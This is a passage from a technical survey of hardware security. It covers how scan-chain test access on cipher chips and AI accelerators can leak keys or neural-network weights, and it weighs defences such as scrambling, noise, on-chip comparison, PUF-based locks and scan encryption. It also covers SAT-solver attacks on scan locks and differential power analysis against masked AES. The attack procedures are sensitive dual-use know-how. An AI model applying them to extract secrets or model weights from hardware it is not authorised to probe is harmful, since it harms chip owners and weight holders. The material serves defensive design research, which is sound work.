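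Ali and his co-authors describe the overhead as minimal. A swap made in the wiring adds no gates but may lengthen some wires. The ties also rule out any test pattern that needs P and Q to change separately. This should reduce test coverage only slightly on a cipher, since random data generally tests cipher circuits well.

### Reordering the chain at random

The designer can scramble what comes out of the chain instead of restricting what goes in. Hely and colleagues designed a scrambler against attackers who probe the scan chain in functional mode. It divides the chain into segments and places multiplexers between them. When the chip receives a valid test key, the multiplexers connect the segments in a fixed order and the chain works normally. Otherwise a random number generator sets the multiplexers and changes the order at regular intervals.

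The scrambler was tested on a DES chip with two segments. The attacker encrypted two inputs that differed in one bit, which should change one cell of the DES register after two clock cycles. With a valid test key, the two outputs differed only at position 16 of the chain. Without the key, and with the order changing every four clock cycles, the outputs differed at positions 18, 19, 20, 21, 85 and 133. A second attempt gave positions 6, 23, 95, 121, 124 and 133, so neither attempt's list included the true position, 16.

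The scrambler increased the area of the scan circuitry by 15%, which was 1.8% of the DES block's area. It raised power use during encryption by less than 1%, not counting the random number generator, which most cryptographic chips already have for making keys.

Two attempts at locating one bit are weak evidence that the design is secure. If the order changes only every four pulses, up to four bits leave the chain before the first change. With two segments, those bits come from the end of one segment, the end of the other, or the scan input. An attacker who repeats the same encryption many times could learn to tell these cases apart and read the last few cells of both segments. One key-dependent cell among them might be enough for an attack. Changing the order on every pulse would let the attacker read fewer cells, but would use more power.

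Ege and colleagues simulated their attack on scrambled chains combined with each of the three commercial test structures. The attack found the key byte in all 1,000 random arrangements they tried for each structure. Das reports that the older attack, which counts changed bits, succeeded in 18.5% to 63.8% of cases. However, Ege and colleagues assumed that the order depends on the test input, so their attacker could get the same order by repeating an input. They assumed this because they found no clear description of how to build the scrambler. Their perfect success rate therefore doesn't apply to a chip that takes its order from a true random number generator.

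Li and colleagues still consider reordering sub-chains insecure, because an attacker who obtains the chain's complete contents may be able to undo it.

### Inverters and XOR gates in the chain

A simpler defence places inverters at secret points in the chain, so that some bits come out flipped. Suppose a chain of four cells has one inverter between cells 1 and 2 and another between cells 3 and 4, and bits leave after cell 4. The bits in cells 2 and 3 pass through one inverter and come out flipped. The bit in cell 1 passes through both and comes out unchanged, as does the bit in cell 4, which passes through neither.

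| | Cells 1 to 4 | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 1011 | 1101 |
| Second run | 1001 | 1111 |
| XOR of the two runs | 0010 | 0010 |

The inverters flip the same positions in both readings, so the difference between the readings doesn't change. Differential scan attacks use only that difference, so the inverters don't stop them. Das confirmed this on an RSA circuit with 9,260 flip-flops and a compactor, adding 4,630 inverters in one version and 6,180 in another, and the attack recovered the key both times. It also succeeded on an elliptic-curve circuit with inverters at half and at three-quarters of the flip-flops.

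An attacker can also find the inverters directly. Li and colleagues explain that a reset sets every cell to 0, so any 1 in the output comes from the inverters. In the example, an all-zero chain would read 0110, which shows that the values from cells 2 and 3 are inverted. A chip that also uses mode reset would reveal this pattern every time it entered test mode.

XOR gates that mix each passing bit with a later cell's contents are harder to locate, but researchers found ways to work out their positions in two successive designs. A third version uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations, to switch the gates in and out unpredictably. As of 2019, Li and colleagues knew of no successful attack on this version.

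Another design replaces some scan cells with versions that also store an earlier value and XOR it with the data passing through. The flips then change over time, so they no longer cancel between two runs. Das puts the area overhead at up to 16%, depending on how many cells the designer replaces. Li and colleagues warn that fault coverage may fall.

### Adding random bits to the response

Da Rolt and colleagues proposed two ways to disguise a chip's test responses with pseudo-random bits.

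The first method XORs random bits onto the round register's data and removes them before the next round. The extra gates in the cipher's path slow it down. Das describes a lower-overhead version that masks only one of the bits entering the compactor on each clock pulse. Because the compactor XORs those bits together, one random bit is enough to mask the result.

The second method XORs the compactor's output with the sequence from a 128-bit linear feedback shift register and leaves the round register unchanged. The sequence starts from a value that depends on the input and the key, so the attacker can't calculate it. The method doesn't slow the cipher, but it adds around 5% to the area of an AES chip.

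One suggested starting value is the content of the round register, which looks unsafe if the scan chain then exposes that same value. The compactor and the feedback register combine bits only by XOR, so the difference between two disguised outputs depends only on the difference between the two register values. In the attack by Ege and colleagues, a correct guess produces the same register difference for every pair of inputs. The disguised outputs would then also differ in the same way each time, so the attacker could still recognise the correct guess. A value from a later round would avoid this, because further S-boxes would have scrambled the difference.

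Das proposes a smaller circuit that corrupts only some of the output. A feedback register selects certain clock cycles, and in those cycles a true random number generator determines whether the compactor's output bit flips. The circuit takes about 107 gates, or 0.61% of a 17,484-gate AES circuit. The tester knows which cycles the register selects, ignores the output in those cycles, and repeats that part of the test until it falls in an unselected cycle.

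Das simulated one attacker who knows nothing about the defence and another who repeats the same input to identify the noisy bits and discard them.

| Cycles that can carry noise | Success, attacker unaware of noise | Success, attacker discards noisy bits | Added test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 63.3% | 81.4% | 7% |
| 1 in 8 | 23.6% | 52.5% | 14% |
| 1 in 4 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 33% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 100% |
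| all | 0.9% | 0% | no clean cycle to read |

The last column is calculated. Das gives the added test time as 1/n when one cycle in n can carry noise, but a repeated cycle can also be noisy, which raises the figure to 1/(n − 1). The most secure setting allows noise in every cycle and makes the chip untestable. The next most secure setting doubles the test time, a much larger overhead than 107 gates.

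Even at that setting, half the cycles are undisturbed. Discarding the other half should weaken an attack that needs only one visible key-dependent bit much less than an attack that counts changed bits.

### Input swapping and the network attack

No researcher appears to have tested any of these defences on an accelerator, so their value there has to be judged by analysing the published attacks. Swapping decompressor outputs would leave every reading in Potluri and Aysu's attack on neural networks unchanged, because the attack never uses the scan input, although they list output swapping as a possible remedy. Scan-cell swapping changes the order of the outgoing bits, but they already assume the attacker has reverse-engineered that order.

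Input swapping would matter if an attacker tried to read weights in test mode by loading values into an arithmetic unit. It would still protect weights less than it protects a key. The unwanted change it makes to the input ruins the attack on AES, but a multiply-and-add unit has no S-box, so there the change only adds a known term to a sum. Suppose the swap ties the lowest bit of the input to the lowest bit of the running total, so the attacker can only set both to 1 or both to 0. With both at 1, the unit computes 1 × w + 1, and the attacker subtracts 1 to get w.

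### Reordering whole activations

The effect of swapping outputs depends on whether the swap moves whole numbers or the bits inside them. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron has weights 2 and 1 and no bias, and the second has weights 1 and 3 and a bias of 1. The next layer has one neuron, which multiplies the first activation by 4 and the second by 5 and adds the products.

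If both inputs are 1, the activations are 3 and 5, and the final output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 37. Suppose the chip always swaps the two activations as it scans them out. The attacker reads 5 and 3, and mistakes the second neuron's weights for the first's. In the next layer, the swapped readings lead the attacker to recover the weights as 5 and 4 instead of 4 and 5. The attacker's copy then computes 5 × 5 + 4 × 3, which is also 37.

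The two outputs agree for every input because the attacker has only numbered the neurons differently. The same holds for the least-squares attack by Jiang and colleagues, because a fixed exchange carries through consistently from one layer to the next. The order does matter in the network's final layer, where it determines which output stands for which digit, but the attacker can work out the order by comparing the copy's answers with the chip's.

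Changing the order of the numbers at random for each reading hinders the least-squares attack, which uses random inputs, because the attacker no longer knows which number belongs to which neuron. With 10 neurons, each reading could be in any of about 3.6 million orders.

However, the attacker can still match activations between runs by changing the input in small steps. In the two-neuron example, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 changes the activations from 3 and 5 to 3.2 and 5.1. The attacker can pair 3.2 with 3 and 5.1 with 5 in whatever order they arrive, and the slopes give the weights 2 and 1. This is harder in wide layers, where many activations lie close together, and on chips that round their results so coarsely that a small step changes nothing. Randomly reordering complete values forces the attacker back to a slower method, but doesn't hide the weights.

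### Swapping the bits inside a number

Swapping bits within an activation disrupts the attacks more, because they need its actual value. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 3, no bias and a 4-bit output, on a chip that always swaps the bit worth 8 with the bit worth 1.

| Input | True output | True bits | Bits after the swap | Value the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0011 | 1010 | 10 |
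| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0110 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1001 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 0101 | 5 |

The true output rises by 3 at each step, but the readings change by −4, +3 and −4, so their slope no longer gives the weight.

A fixed swap works only until the attacker learns it. Doubling the input reveals the swap, just as it reveals the order of the scan cells in a test-mode attack on weights. With inputs 1, 2 and 4 in turn, the four scanned positions, from left to right, show 1-0-0, 0-1-1, 1-1-0 and 0-0-1. Each bit shows what the next lower bit showed one reading earlier, so only one arrangement fits, in which the first position is worth 1, the third 2, the second 4 and the last 8.

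A neuron's bias would spoil the doubling, because the bias stays the same when the input doubles. But the attacker can first load a network with a weight of 1 and no bias, so that the activation register repeats the input. For a 16-bit register, the attacker gives each bit a different four-digit binary number and sends four inputs. The nth input has a 1 in every bit whose number has a 1 as its nth digit. The four readings at each scan position then give the number of the register bit that appears there. The attacker assigns 0000 to the sign bit, because it is always 0 after ReLU.

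This works on any accelerator, such as the TPU, that accepts an unapproved network. The attacker needs to do it only once, and could do it on a chip that holds no valuable weights, because the wiring is the same in every chip of that model. A fixed swap protects an accelerator less than a cipher chip, where input swapping keeps working after the attacker knows the wiring.

### Random bit order and random noise

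If the chip shuffles an activation's bits differently on every reading, the attacker can't learn their order but can still count the 1s. This count is the activation's Hamming weight, which power attacks also estimate, but here the attacker gets it without measurement noise.

The number of 1s in a register reveals less than its value. A weight of 3 gives the same count as a weight of 6 or 12 for every input, because doubling a number only shifts its bits, provided the register has room. Adding a known contribution from another input can distinguish these weights. If that contribution is 1, an input of 1 on the unknown weight gives 4, 7 or 13, which have one, three and three 1s in binary. If it is 3, the weights 6 and 12 give 9 and 15, which have two and four. Recovering a large network this way would take many more readings than measuring slopes.

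Noise of the kind Das proposes would protect an activation only against an attacker who can't repeat a run. With noise possible in every second cycle, each bit is read wrongly a quarter of the time. A complete test requires the noisy cycles to fall in different places on each run. If they do, the attacker can read the same activation 51 times and take the majority value of each bit, which leaves less than a 1% chance of any error in a 64-bit activation. At this noise rate, the defence makes the attacker do about 50 times as much work and doubles the manufacturer's test time.

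Disguising the output with a secret pseudo-random sequence holds up better against repeated scans. Based on the 5% overhead on an AES chip, it would take roughly 1,600 gates, far fewer than the 8,900 estimated for mirroring Eyeriss's weight inputs. But the AES chip's sequence is unpredictable because it starts from the cipher's key and data, and an accelerator without a cipher has no such key. If the sequence started from a random value instead, the tester couldn't recover the output either, so the chip would need to store a secret that it shares with the tester.

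Scrambling inside every number would use more hardware. Eyeriss has 96,768 bits in its register scratchpads. Just exchanging the two halves of each 16-bit number at random would take a multiplexer in front of every group of eight bits, or about 12,000 multiplexers. At the 3.3 gates each assumed earlier, that is about 40,000 gates, more than the 31,234 in an iterative AES circuit, which could encrypt the scan output instead.

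## Locking, encrypting or removing test access

Scrambling makes the scan chain less useful to an attacker who can already operate it. A manufacturer can also restrict who can operate the chain, most simply by disconnecting it permanently after factory testing.

### Blown fuses and self-test

Chip makers commonly put fuses at both ends of the scan chains and blow them after the production test, according to *Thwarting Scan-Based Attacks on Secure-ICs with On-Chip Comparison* (da Rolt, Di Natale and colleagues, 2014). Buyers of the finished device then can't use the chains through the test port. However, da Silva and colleagues warn that an attacker with probes can easily reconnect the scan pins.

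Blown fuses also prevent legitimate testing. Da Rolt and colleagues argue that engineers should test a secure chip again after its secret key is loaded, which may happen long after the factory has blown the fuses. Engineers also can't use scan to diagnose a chip that has failed. Fuses give no protection until they are blown, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Scan and Test Using Obfuscation Throughout Supply Chain*, point out that the foundry and the assembly plant still see unencrypted test data, which they could use to copy the design. This early exposure matters less for keys and weights, which are usually loaded later.

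A chip without usable scan pins can still use built-in self-test, but this makes diagnosis harder and may miss faults that chosen patterns would catch. Random test data should work well for an accelerator's multipliers and adders, since most errors in them reach the output. It probably works less well for the control logic, where some faults appear only with rare combinations of bits. The registers also have to be cleared before the self-test starts, or its signature will depend on data left over from the network.

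### Comparing responses on the chip

Da Rolt and colleagues propose keeping the scan chain but preventing its contents from leaving the chip. The tester shifts in the expected response along with the next test pattern. The chip compares the expected response with the real one bit by bit, and a flip-flop records whether any bit differed. A counter blocks the result until the chip has compared every bit, so the tester learns only whether the whole response matched.

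For 32 chains of 10,000 cells each, the circuit needs 32 flip-flops, 98 gates, 64 buffers and a 14-bit counter. Fault coverage and test time stay the same, because the expected responses enter the chip while the next pattern is loading.

An attacker who knows nothing about a 10,000-cell chain would have to guess all its bits at once. The protection weakens if the tester can make the chip ignore, or mask, some bits. Real tests require masking because some flip-flops hold unpredictable values. An attacker who could mask all but one cell would read that cell with a single test and the whole chain with 10,000 tests. The design therefore limits the number of masked bits per response.

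The attacker's work depends on the number of unknown bits in the chain, not the chain's length, and this matters more for weights than for keys. Suppose a 16-bit activation register has its own scan chain. An attacker can run the network, guess the register's value, and repeat until the chip signals a match, which takes at most 65,536 runs. Putting the register on a chain with thousands of other unknown bits would prevent this, but an attacker who has already recovered the early layers could predict some of those bits.

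On-chip comparison makes diagnosis slow. An engineer normally reads the faulty response and works back to the defect. Here, the engineer has to simulate every fault that the pattern could detect, then shift in each predicted response until one matches, which never happens if the simulation doesn't model the defect.

### Passwords on the test port

A password lets the manufacturer restrict scan access to its own engineers. In one extension of the JTAG standard, the chip compares a key from the tester with a stored one and ignores all test instructions if they differ. Cui, Chang and colleagues object in *A New PUF Based Lock and Key Solution for Secure In-field Testing* that the key is stored in on-chip memory, where an attacker may be able to read or corrupt it.

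Another design, the secure test wrapper, blocks all test access until the tester supplies the right key, but all chips of the same model share one key. If that key leaks, it unlocks test access on all of them, and the manufacturer can't tell which customer or contractor leaked it. The foundry is a likely source, since it needs the key to test new chips.

Passwords can also leak on the circuit board. Boards often connect several chips in a daisy chain, so test data for one chip passes through others. A malicious chip in the chain could record the password or alter the test results. A challenge-response protocol prevents a recorded answer from being reused, because the chip sends a fresh number each time and the tester must reply with a value computed from that number and a secret key. This requires cryptographic circuits in the test logic, and the test data sent afterwards may still be unencrypted.

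A password restricts only who can enter test mode, and mode reset restricts only what they can find there, so mode reset's inventors used both.

### A separate key for each chip

Cui and colleagues avoid the shared key by deriving a different one for each chip from a physical unclonable function. Theirs is a group of 128 flip-flops, which settle into a different pattern of 0s and 1s on each chip when the power comes on. Their procedure has four steps:

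1. The factory tests the chips with scan unlocked. No test key exists yet, so the factory can't leak one.
2. The designer powers up each good chip, which stores its start-up pattern in memory that can be written only once. From then on, the stored pattern controls gates that scramble the scan chain.
3. The designer shifts in a chosen test pattern and compares the scrambled response with the correct one. Knowing where the gates are, the designer can work out the stored pattern and calculate the chip's test key.
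4. In the field, an authorised tester shifts in that key to turn the scrambling off. With a wrong key, the scrambling changes on every clock pulse.

Start-up patterns are normally unreliable because a few bits flip with temperature and age. Storing the pattern once avoids the error-correcting circuits that such schemes usually need.

The lock takes 8,076 gates, of which 4,965 are for a cryptographic hash function that hides the relation between the stored pattern and the test key. The lock adds 3.8% to a pipelined AES circuit with scan and 31.7% to an iterative one. It would be insignificant on an accelerator, since the flip-flops in the TPU's array alone need more than 26 million gates at the count used earlier. Zhou, Cui and colleagues reduce the overhead further in *A Low-overhead PUF-based Secure Scan Design* by reusing the existing scan circuits.

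The scheme moves the risk to the designer, who must store a key for every chip sold and deliver the right key whenever a chip needs testing.

### Encrypting the scan data

Scan encryption leaves the scan chain working but puts a cipher at each end. The tester encrypts the test patterns, and the chip decrypts them on the way in and encrypts the responses on the way out. Without the key, an outsider cannot set chosen bits or read the results.

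Valea and colleagues found a flaw in three published designs that used stream ciphers. The chips restarted the same pseudo-random sequence, or keystream, after each reset or whenever the user resent the same key or challenge. An attacker could therefore collect two responses encrypted with the same keystream. XORing them cancels the keystream and leaves the difference between the two unencrypted responses, which is enough for a differential scan attack.

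Their repair generates a new random starting value at every reset. The tester reads this value through the JTAG port and combines it with the secret key to reproduce the keystream. The starting value can be public because the keystream also depends on the key.

Block ciphers, which encrypt 64 or 128 bits at a time, don't have this problem. Valea and colleagues chain the blocks so that identical blocks of data don't produce identical outputs. Otherwise an attacker could compare two runs and see which parts of the scan chain had changed.

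They measured both kinds on several circuits. The table gives results for a pipelined AES chip and for LEON3, a processor about five times its size. The stream cipher figures exclude the random number generator.

| Scan cipher | Added area (µm²) | Area overhead, AES chip | Area overhead, LEON3 | Added test time, AES chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium, stream | 5,409 | 1.47% | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| PRESENT used as a stream cipher | 6,834 | 1.86% | 0.36% | 0.005% |
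| AES used as a stream cipher | 48,118 | 13.08% | 2.53% | 0.007% |
| PRESENT, block | 10,916 | 2.97% | 0.57% | 0.81% |
| SKINNY, block | 10,172 | 2.76% | 0.53% | 0.81% |

Trivium looks best, but it needs a random number generator, which takes up another 31,200 µm², or about 15,000 gates. If the chip doesn't already have one, the total comes to nearly 10% of the AES chip's area, and SKINNY is smaller.

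The block ciphers lengthen testing because the scan data must be padded. The AES chip has 7,873 scan cells, one more than a multiple of 64, so every pattern needs 63 extra clock pulses. Valea and colleagues cut the added test time to 0.013% by adding 63 flip-flops that make more of the logic visible to the tester, which raised SKINNY's area overhead to 3.27%.

Stream ciphers use much less power than block ciphers when many scan chains run in parallel. For 32 chains shifting at 10 MHz, the stream cipher Trivium used 36 microwatts. The block cipher SKINNY had to run at 190 MHz to encrypt the data fast enough and used 1,168 microwatts, which is still tiny compared with the power a data-centre chip uses. Both work with test compression because they sit outside the decompressor and compactor.

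By the same conversion as for the random number generator, Trivium takes about 2,600 gates and SKINNY about 4,900. Either cipher would take fewer than the 8,900 gates estimated for mirroring the weight inputs on Eyeriss, and would cover every register in the chain instead of only the weights. But encryption doesn't stop someone from placing a probe between the scan cells and the cipher, and it hides nothing from someone who has the key.

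### Secret gates and the solver attack

Scan locking, also called scan obfuscation, is a lighter alternative to encryption. The designer places XOR gates between scan cells and connects each to one bit of a secret key, so that a key bit of 1 inverts the data passing through. A reset reveals the fixed inverters described in the previous section. A lock can hide its inversions better, and shifting known bits straight through the chain reveals only whether the total number of inversions is odd or even.

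Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues (2019) broke such locks in *ScanSAT* with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The attacker needs a working chip and its circuit diagram, from reverse engineering or a leak. The attacker first writes the shifting as a formula, in which each bit arrives in its cell XORed with the key bits it passed on the way in, and leaves XORed with the key bits on the way out. This turns the chain and the logic into an ordinary circuit in which only the key is unknown.

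For example, a scan chain might have three cells, with one secret gate between cells 1 and 2 and another between cells 2 and 3. During capture, the logic leaves cell 1 unchanged and swaps the contents of cells 2 and 3. The attacker shifts in 000.

| Secret key | Cells after loading | Cells after capture | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 01 | 001 | 010 | 100 |
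| 10 | 011 | 011 | 111 |
| 11 | 010 | 001 | 011 |

Every key gives a different reading, so a single pattern is enough to identify the correct one. On a larger circuit, the solver looks for an input on which at least two of the remaining keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries this input on the chip and discards the keys whose outputs don't match the chip's. The attacker repeats this until all the remaining keys give the same outputs for every input.

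Alrahis and colleagues tested the attack on four standard circuits with 128-bit keys and found the key every time, using between 1 and 19 patterns. The attack took from 9 seconds to about an hour and a half without scan compression, and up to eight hours with it. It also broke chains whose order depended on a 64-bit key. Mode reset doesn't help, because the attack never leaves test mode.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had designed a stronger lock, which changes its key as testing proceeds. A linear feedback shift register generates the keys from a secret seed. The seed is the weak point because every later key is an XOR of some of its bits, so each pattern gives the solver more information about the same 128 unknowns. Alrahis and colleagues changed the key after every pattern and still recovered the seed in under three hours on the largest circuit. In two of the 20 tests the solver ran out of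 time with 2 and 9 bits unknown, leaving at most 512 seeds to try.

Changing the key on every clock pulse doesn't help much either. *DynUnlock* (2020) reports attacks on ten circuits with ten seeds each. The attack found the exact seed for 70% of the circuits and left at most 128 candidates for the others.

These tests used small circuits, and the time rose steeply with size. Alrahis and colleagues needed 9 seconds for a circuit of 16,000 gates but 5,771 seconds for one of 231,000. Solving for an entire accelerator with billions of gates looks impractical, but an attacker may not need to. In *Protecting Dynamically Obfuscated Scan Chain Architecture from DOSCrack*, Wu, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2025) recover the seed by shifting data through the chain without using the chip's logic, so the size of the accelerator's arithmetic circuits would make no difference.

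Wu and colleagues cite an earlier solver attack on the changing-key design that had not succeeded after 20 days, which seems to conflict with the three-hour result. The slower attack copied the circuit once for every clock cycle, whereas Alrahis and colleagues replaced the shifting with a formula. Much of a lock's apparent strength can therefore depend on how the attacker models it. The same caution applies to the repair that Wu and colleagues propose, which replaces the linear register with a non-linear one. Their own attack on it timed out after 10 days when the seed exceeded 32 bits, but that is a single attack, run by the designers of the repair.

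Self-test, on-chip comparison and scan encryption resist the solver attack, according to Alrahis and colleagues. The per-chip lock by Cui and colleagues may be vulnerable to it. Their security analysis assumes that an attacker doesn't know where the scrambling gates are, but a solver attack starts from the full circuit diagram. The stored pattern is also fixed, so a solver might recover it and undo the scrambling without learning the test key.

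An attacker who breaks a scan lock gains only ordinary scan access. If the chip also makes its secret unavailable in test mode and clears its registers when it enters that mode, the attacker still finds nothing useful.

### Retesting accelerators in service

Losing scan does little harm on a smart card. The card does one job, and a wrong bit inside the cipher scrambles the whole output, so a faulty card usually stops working and the bank replaces it. A faulty accelerator can keep running, because a stuck wire inside a multiplier may make the results slightly wrong for only some inputs.

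Engineers call this silent data corruption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* explains that these errors trigger no log entry or alarm, so they can spread through later computations before anyone notices. Tracing them to one chip can take a lot of work. The article cites a white paper on the problem by engineers from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The abstract of NVIDIA's @Scale talk *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* describes the effect on training and running large language models as poorly understood.

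Rare defects are more likely to affect large clusters. If one chip in 10,000 had a silent defect, a card holder would almost never have one, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of including at least one. Wrong results from a defective chip could then enter the weights that all the chips share.

Data-centre operators therefore test their chips in service. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes software that tests installed GPUs at several levels. The shortest takes under 2.5 seconds, and the second takes under 2.5 minutes on four-GPU systems and under 10.5 minutes on eight-GPU systems. Running the second level once a week on an eight-GPU system would use about 0.1% of its time. NVIDIA says this software doesn't replace its field diagnosis tools, and its *GPU Debug Guidelines* tell operators to run both after certain errors.

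NVIDIA also collects fault data across its customers' machines through its Fleet Intelligence service, which combines continuous monitoring with periodic health checks. NVIDIA plans to use the data to predict failures. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026 for three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips.

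Tests that run programs on the chip don't need scan access, so they would still work with the fuses blown. But they detect a defect only if a program puts the right values on the faulty wire and the error reaches a result that the test checks. Scan was invented to remove this difficulty, which also explains the chip industry's interest in scan tests for installed chips.

An accelerator could run scan tests without giving outsiders access to the chain by storing the patterns, shifting them in under its own control and reporting only pass or fail. For a chip like Eyeriss, with about 97,000 register bits in its scratchpads, 500 patterns would take 6 megabytes of storage and 5 seconds at 10 MHz. Tenfold compression would reduce these to 0.6 megabytes and half a second. Clearing and reloading the weights would add only milliseconds.

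This finds bad chips but doesn't show why they are bad. To learn whether a defect comes from wear, a weak spot in the design or a bad batch, the maker needs the full test response, and the same cause may affect thousands of other chips still in use. A bank can do without that diagnosis when one card fails, but a company whose training runs depend on finding the next bad chip has more reason to keep test access, which requires someone to hold the key.

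### Who holds the test keys

The person allowed to test a cipher chip is often already entitled to know its secret. Da Silva and colleagues base their encryption scheme on this assumption, reusing the chip's existing key management so that only people already entrusted with a key can read the scan data.

Payment cards and television decoders are partial exceptions, because the person holding the chip is the expected attacker. But the bank or broadcaster that owns the secret also orders the chips, so it can insist on blown fuses or keep the test keys itself.

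With rented accelerators, one company designs the chip, another runs the data centre, and a third supplies the weights. The chip's test lock is in place before any customer's weights arrive, and the customer may change from one day to the next. A test engineer has a good reason to read the chip's registers but no right to the customer's network in them. This problem disappears when one company does everything, as Google did when it ran its own networks on its own TPUs.

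| Who holds the test key | What this makes easy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | diagnosing failed chips from any customer | a leak of its key store could open every chip it has sold |
| Data-centre operator | retesting on site, without shipping chips | the operator already controls the machine and could read its customers' weights |
| Owner of the weights | refusing tests while its network is loaded | the operator can't test a chip without its customer's help |

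Each choice in the table has a drawback because the table is based on the assumption that anyone with the test key can read the weights. The chip can prevent this by erasing its registers, buffers and decryption key before it accepts the test key, so that the key holder can use the scan chain to test the chip but not to read the weights. The maker could then keep a separate test key for each chip, and the operator could request it when that chip fails.

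The weights' owner still needs evidence that the chip behaves this way. Remote attestation could supply it. The chip would sign a report on its own state, and the owner would send the decryption key for the weights only if the report was satisfactory. NVIDIA's fleet service already checks signed measurements from GPUs to verify their integrity. For this purpose, the report would have to include the state of the test port, and the chip would have to discard the decryption key as soon as that state changed. An owner who distrusts the chip maker gains little from such a report, because the maker designs both the test lock and the circuit that signs the report.

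## Masking and hiding in cipher hardware

A chip's power use varies with its data, even if its test port is locked and its registers are erased before every test. An attacker can measure the current by putting a small resistor in the supply line and recording the voltage across it. In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* described how to work out a key from such recordings and reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. Designers can defend against this with hiding, which makes the leak harder to measure, and masking, which makes the chip compute on random values.

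### Testing a key guess

Differential power analysis is older than correlation power analysis and simpler, because it predicts one bit instead of the number of 1s in a register. An attack on one byte of an AES key has four steps:

1. The attacker records a power trace for each of several thousand encryptions with known inputs.
2. For one candidate key byte, the attacker computes what one chosen bit of the S-box output would have been in each encryption.
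3. The attacker sorts the traces into two groups, those where the bit would have been 0 and those where it would have been 1, and averages each group.
4. The attacker subtracts one average from the other.

If the candidate is right, one group contains every run in which the chip handled a 1, and the difference spikes at the moment the chip handled that bit. If the candidate is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the difference is nearly flat. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for each of the 256 candidates, using the same recordings.

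Averaging many traces can reveal an effect much smaller than the noise. Using 10,000 traces from a smart card, Kocher and his co-authors found that one bit changed the current by about 40 microamps. The current's ordinary variation at that moment was several times larger, but the effect still appeared as a clear spike.

Suppose the bit changes the power by δ, and everything else makes the power vary with a standard deviation of σ. With m traces split evenly, the difference between the two averages has a random error of 2σ/√m. For the spike to be five times as large as this error, the attacker needs

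m = 100 × (σ/δ)²

traces. If the noise is ten times the signal, that is 10,000 traces. Doubling the noise quadruples the number.

### Hiding

Hiding makes δ smaller or σ larger. Balanced logic represents each bit by a pair of wires, exactly one of which switches in every clock cycle whatever the bit is. The two wires never match perfectly, and Nikova, Rijmen and Schläffer note in *Secure Hardware Implementation of Non-Linear Functions in the Presence of Glitches* that even small asymmetries make an attack possible. By the formula above, an attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces if balancing removes 99% of the signal, but only four times as many if a noise generator doubles σ.

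A chip that computes its 16 S-boxes one after another can shuffle them, picking a new random order for each encryption. The byte under attack then falls in any given cycle only one time in 16, so the spike is 16 times smaller and the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. But the attacker can instead add up the power over all 16 cycles. The sum always includes the target byte, and if the noise in each cycle is independent, the total noise is only four times as large, so the attacker needs only 16 times as many traces. A chip that computes all 16 S-boxes in the same cycle cannot shuffle them, although the 15 that are not under attack add noise.

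Kocher and his co-authors warned designers not to rely on random timing, because attackers have many ways to compensate for it. Several vulnerable products had passed security reviews that used naive methods to process the measurements.

None of these measures makes δ exactly zero, so enough traces will always reveal the key. A designer can limit the number of traces by having the chip count how often it uses a key and stop at a maximum. That maximum depends on an estimate of how many traces the best attack needs, and a better attack can make the estimate wrong. Kocher and his co-authors illustrated the basic method with 1,000 traces, but reported that a refined version found DES keys with fewer than 15 traces from most smart cards. Still, Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005), in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, judged that combining several hiding methods can make attacks almost impossible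 in practice.

### Splitting a value into shares

Masking replaces a secret bit x with two shares, s1 and s2, such that x = s1 XOR s2. The chip picks s1 at random for each encryption and sets s2 to x XOR s1. The shares differ if x is 1 and match if x is 0, but each share on its own is 1 half the time, so the average power the chip uses to handle it doesn't depend on x. The attacker's δ is then zero, and averaging more traces doesn't help.

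The chip must now encrypt without combining the two shares. That is easy for the linear steps of AES, which only move and XOR bits. The chip performs each step separately on s1 and s2, and the XOR of the two results is the correct answer. The S-box is non-linear and needs more care. Designers build it from small multiplications, the simplest of which is an AND gate.

To compute x AND y from shares x1, x2, y1 and y2, the chip needs all four products x1y1, x1y2, x2y1 and x2y2, whose XOR is the answer. It also draws a fresh random bit r and XORs it into both output shares, so r cancels when the shares are combined. The table shows the calculation for x = 1, y = 1 and r = 1.

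| Step | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of x | x1 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
| Shares of y | y1 = 1 | y2 = 0 |
| Product within the share | x1y1 = 0 | x2y2 = 0 |
| Product across shares | x1y2 = 0 | x2y1 = 1 |
| Product across shares, XOR r | 1 | 0 |
| Output share | 0 XOR 1 = 1 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |

The output shares, 1 and 0, XOR to 1, which is correct. Without r, the first output share would be x1y1 XOR x1y2, which equals x1 AND y. That bit is always 0 when y is 0 but is 1 half the time when y is 1, so its power use would reveal y.

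### Glitches

The calculation is safe in theory, but a logic gate's output can change each time an input arrives, so it may switch several times before it settles on the correct value. The short-lived wrong values are called glitches.

If r arrives after the products, the gate that produces the first output share briefly holds x1 AND y, the value that r was supposed to hide. Suppose all the wires start at 0 and the two products arrive together. The gate then switches an average of 0.5 times when y is 0 and once when y is 1. Each switch uses power, so ordinary differential power analysis works again.

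In *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald (2005) demonstrated this on a real chip with one unmasked and two masked AES circuits. They attacked the register that stores each round's result, and then the S-box logic, using a power model that counted the switches in a simulation of the circuit.

| AES circuit | Traces needed, attack on the register | Traces needed, attack on the S-box logic |
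|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 120,000 | 25,000 |
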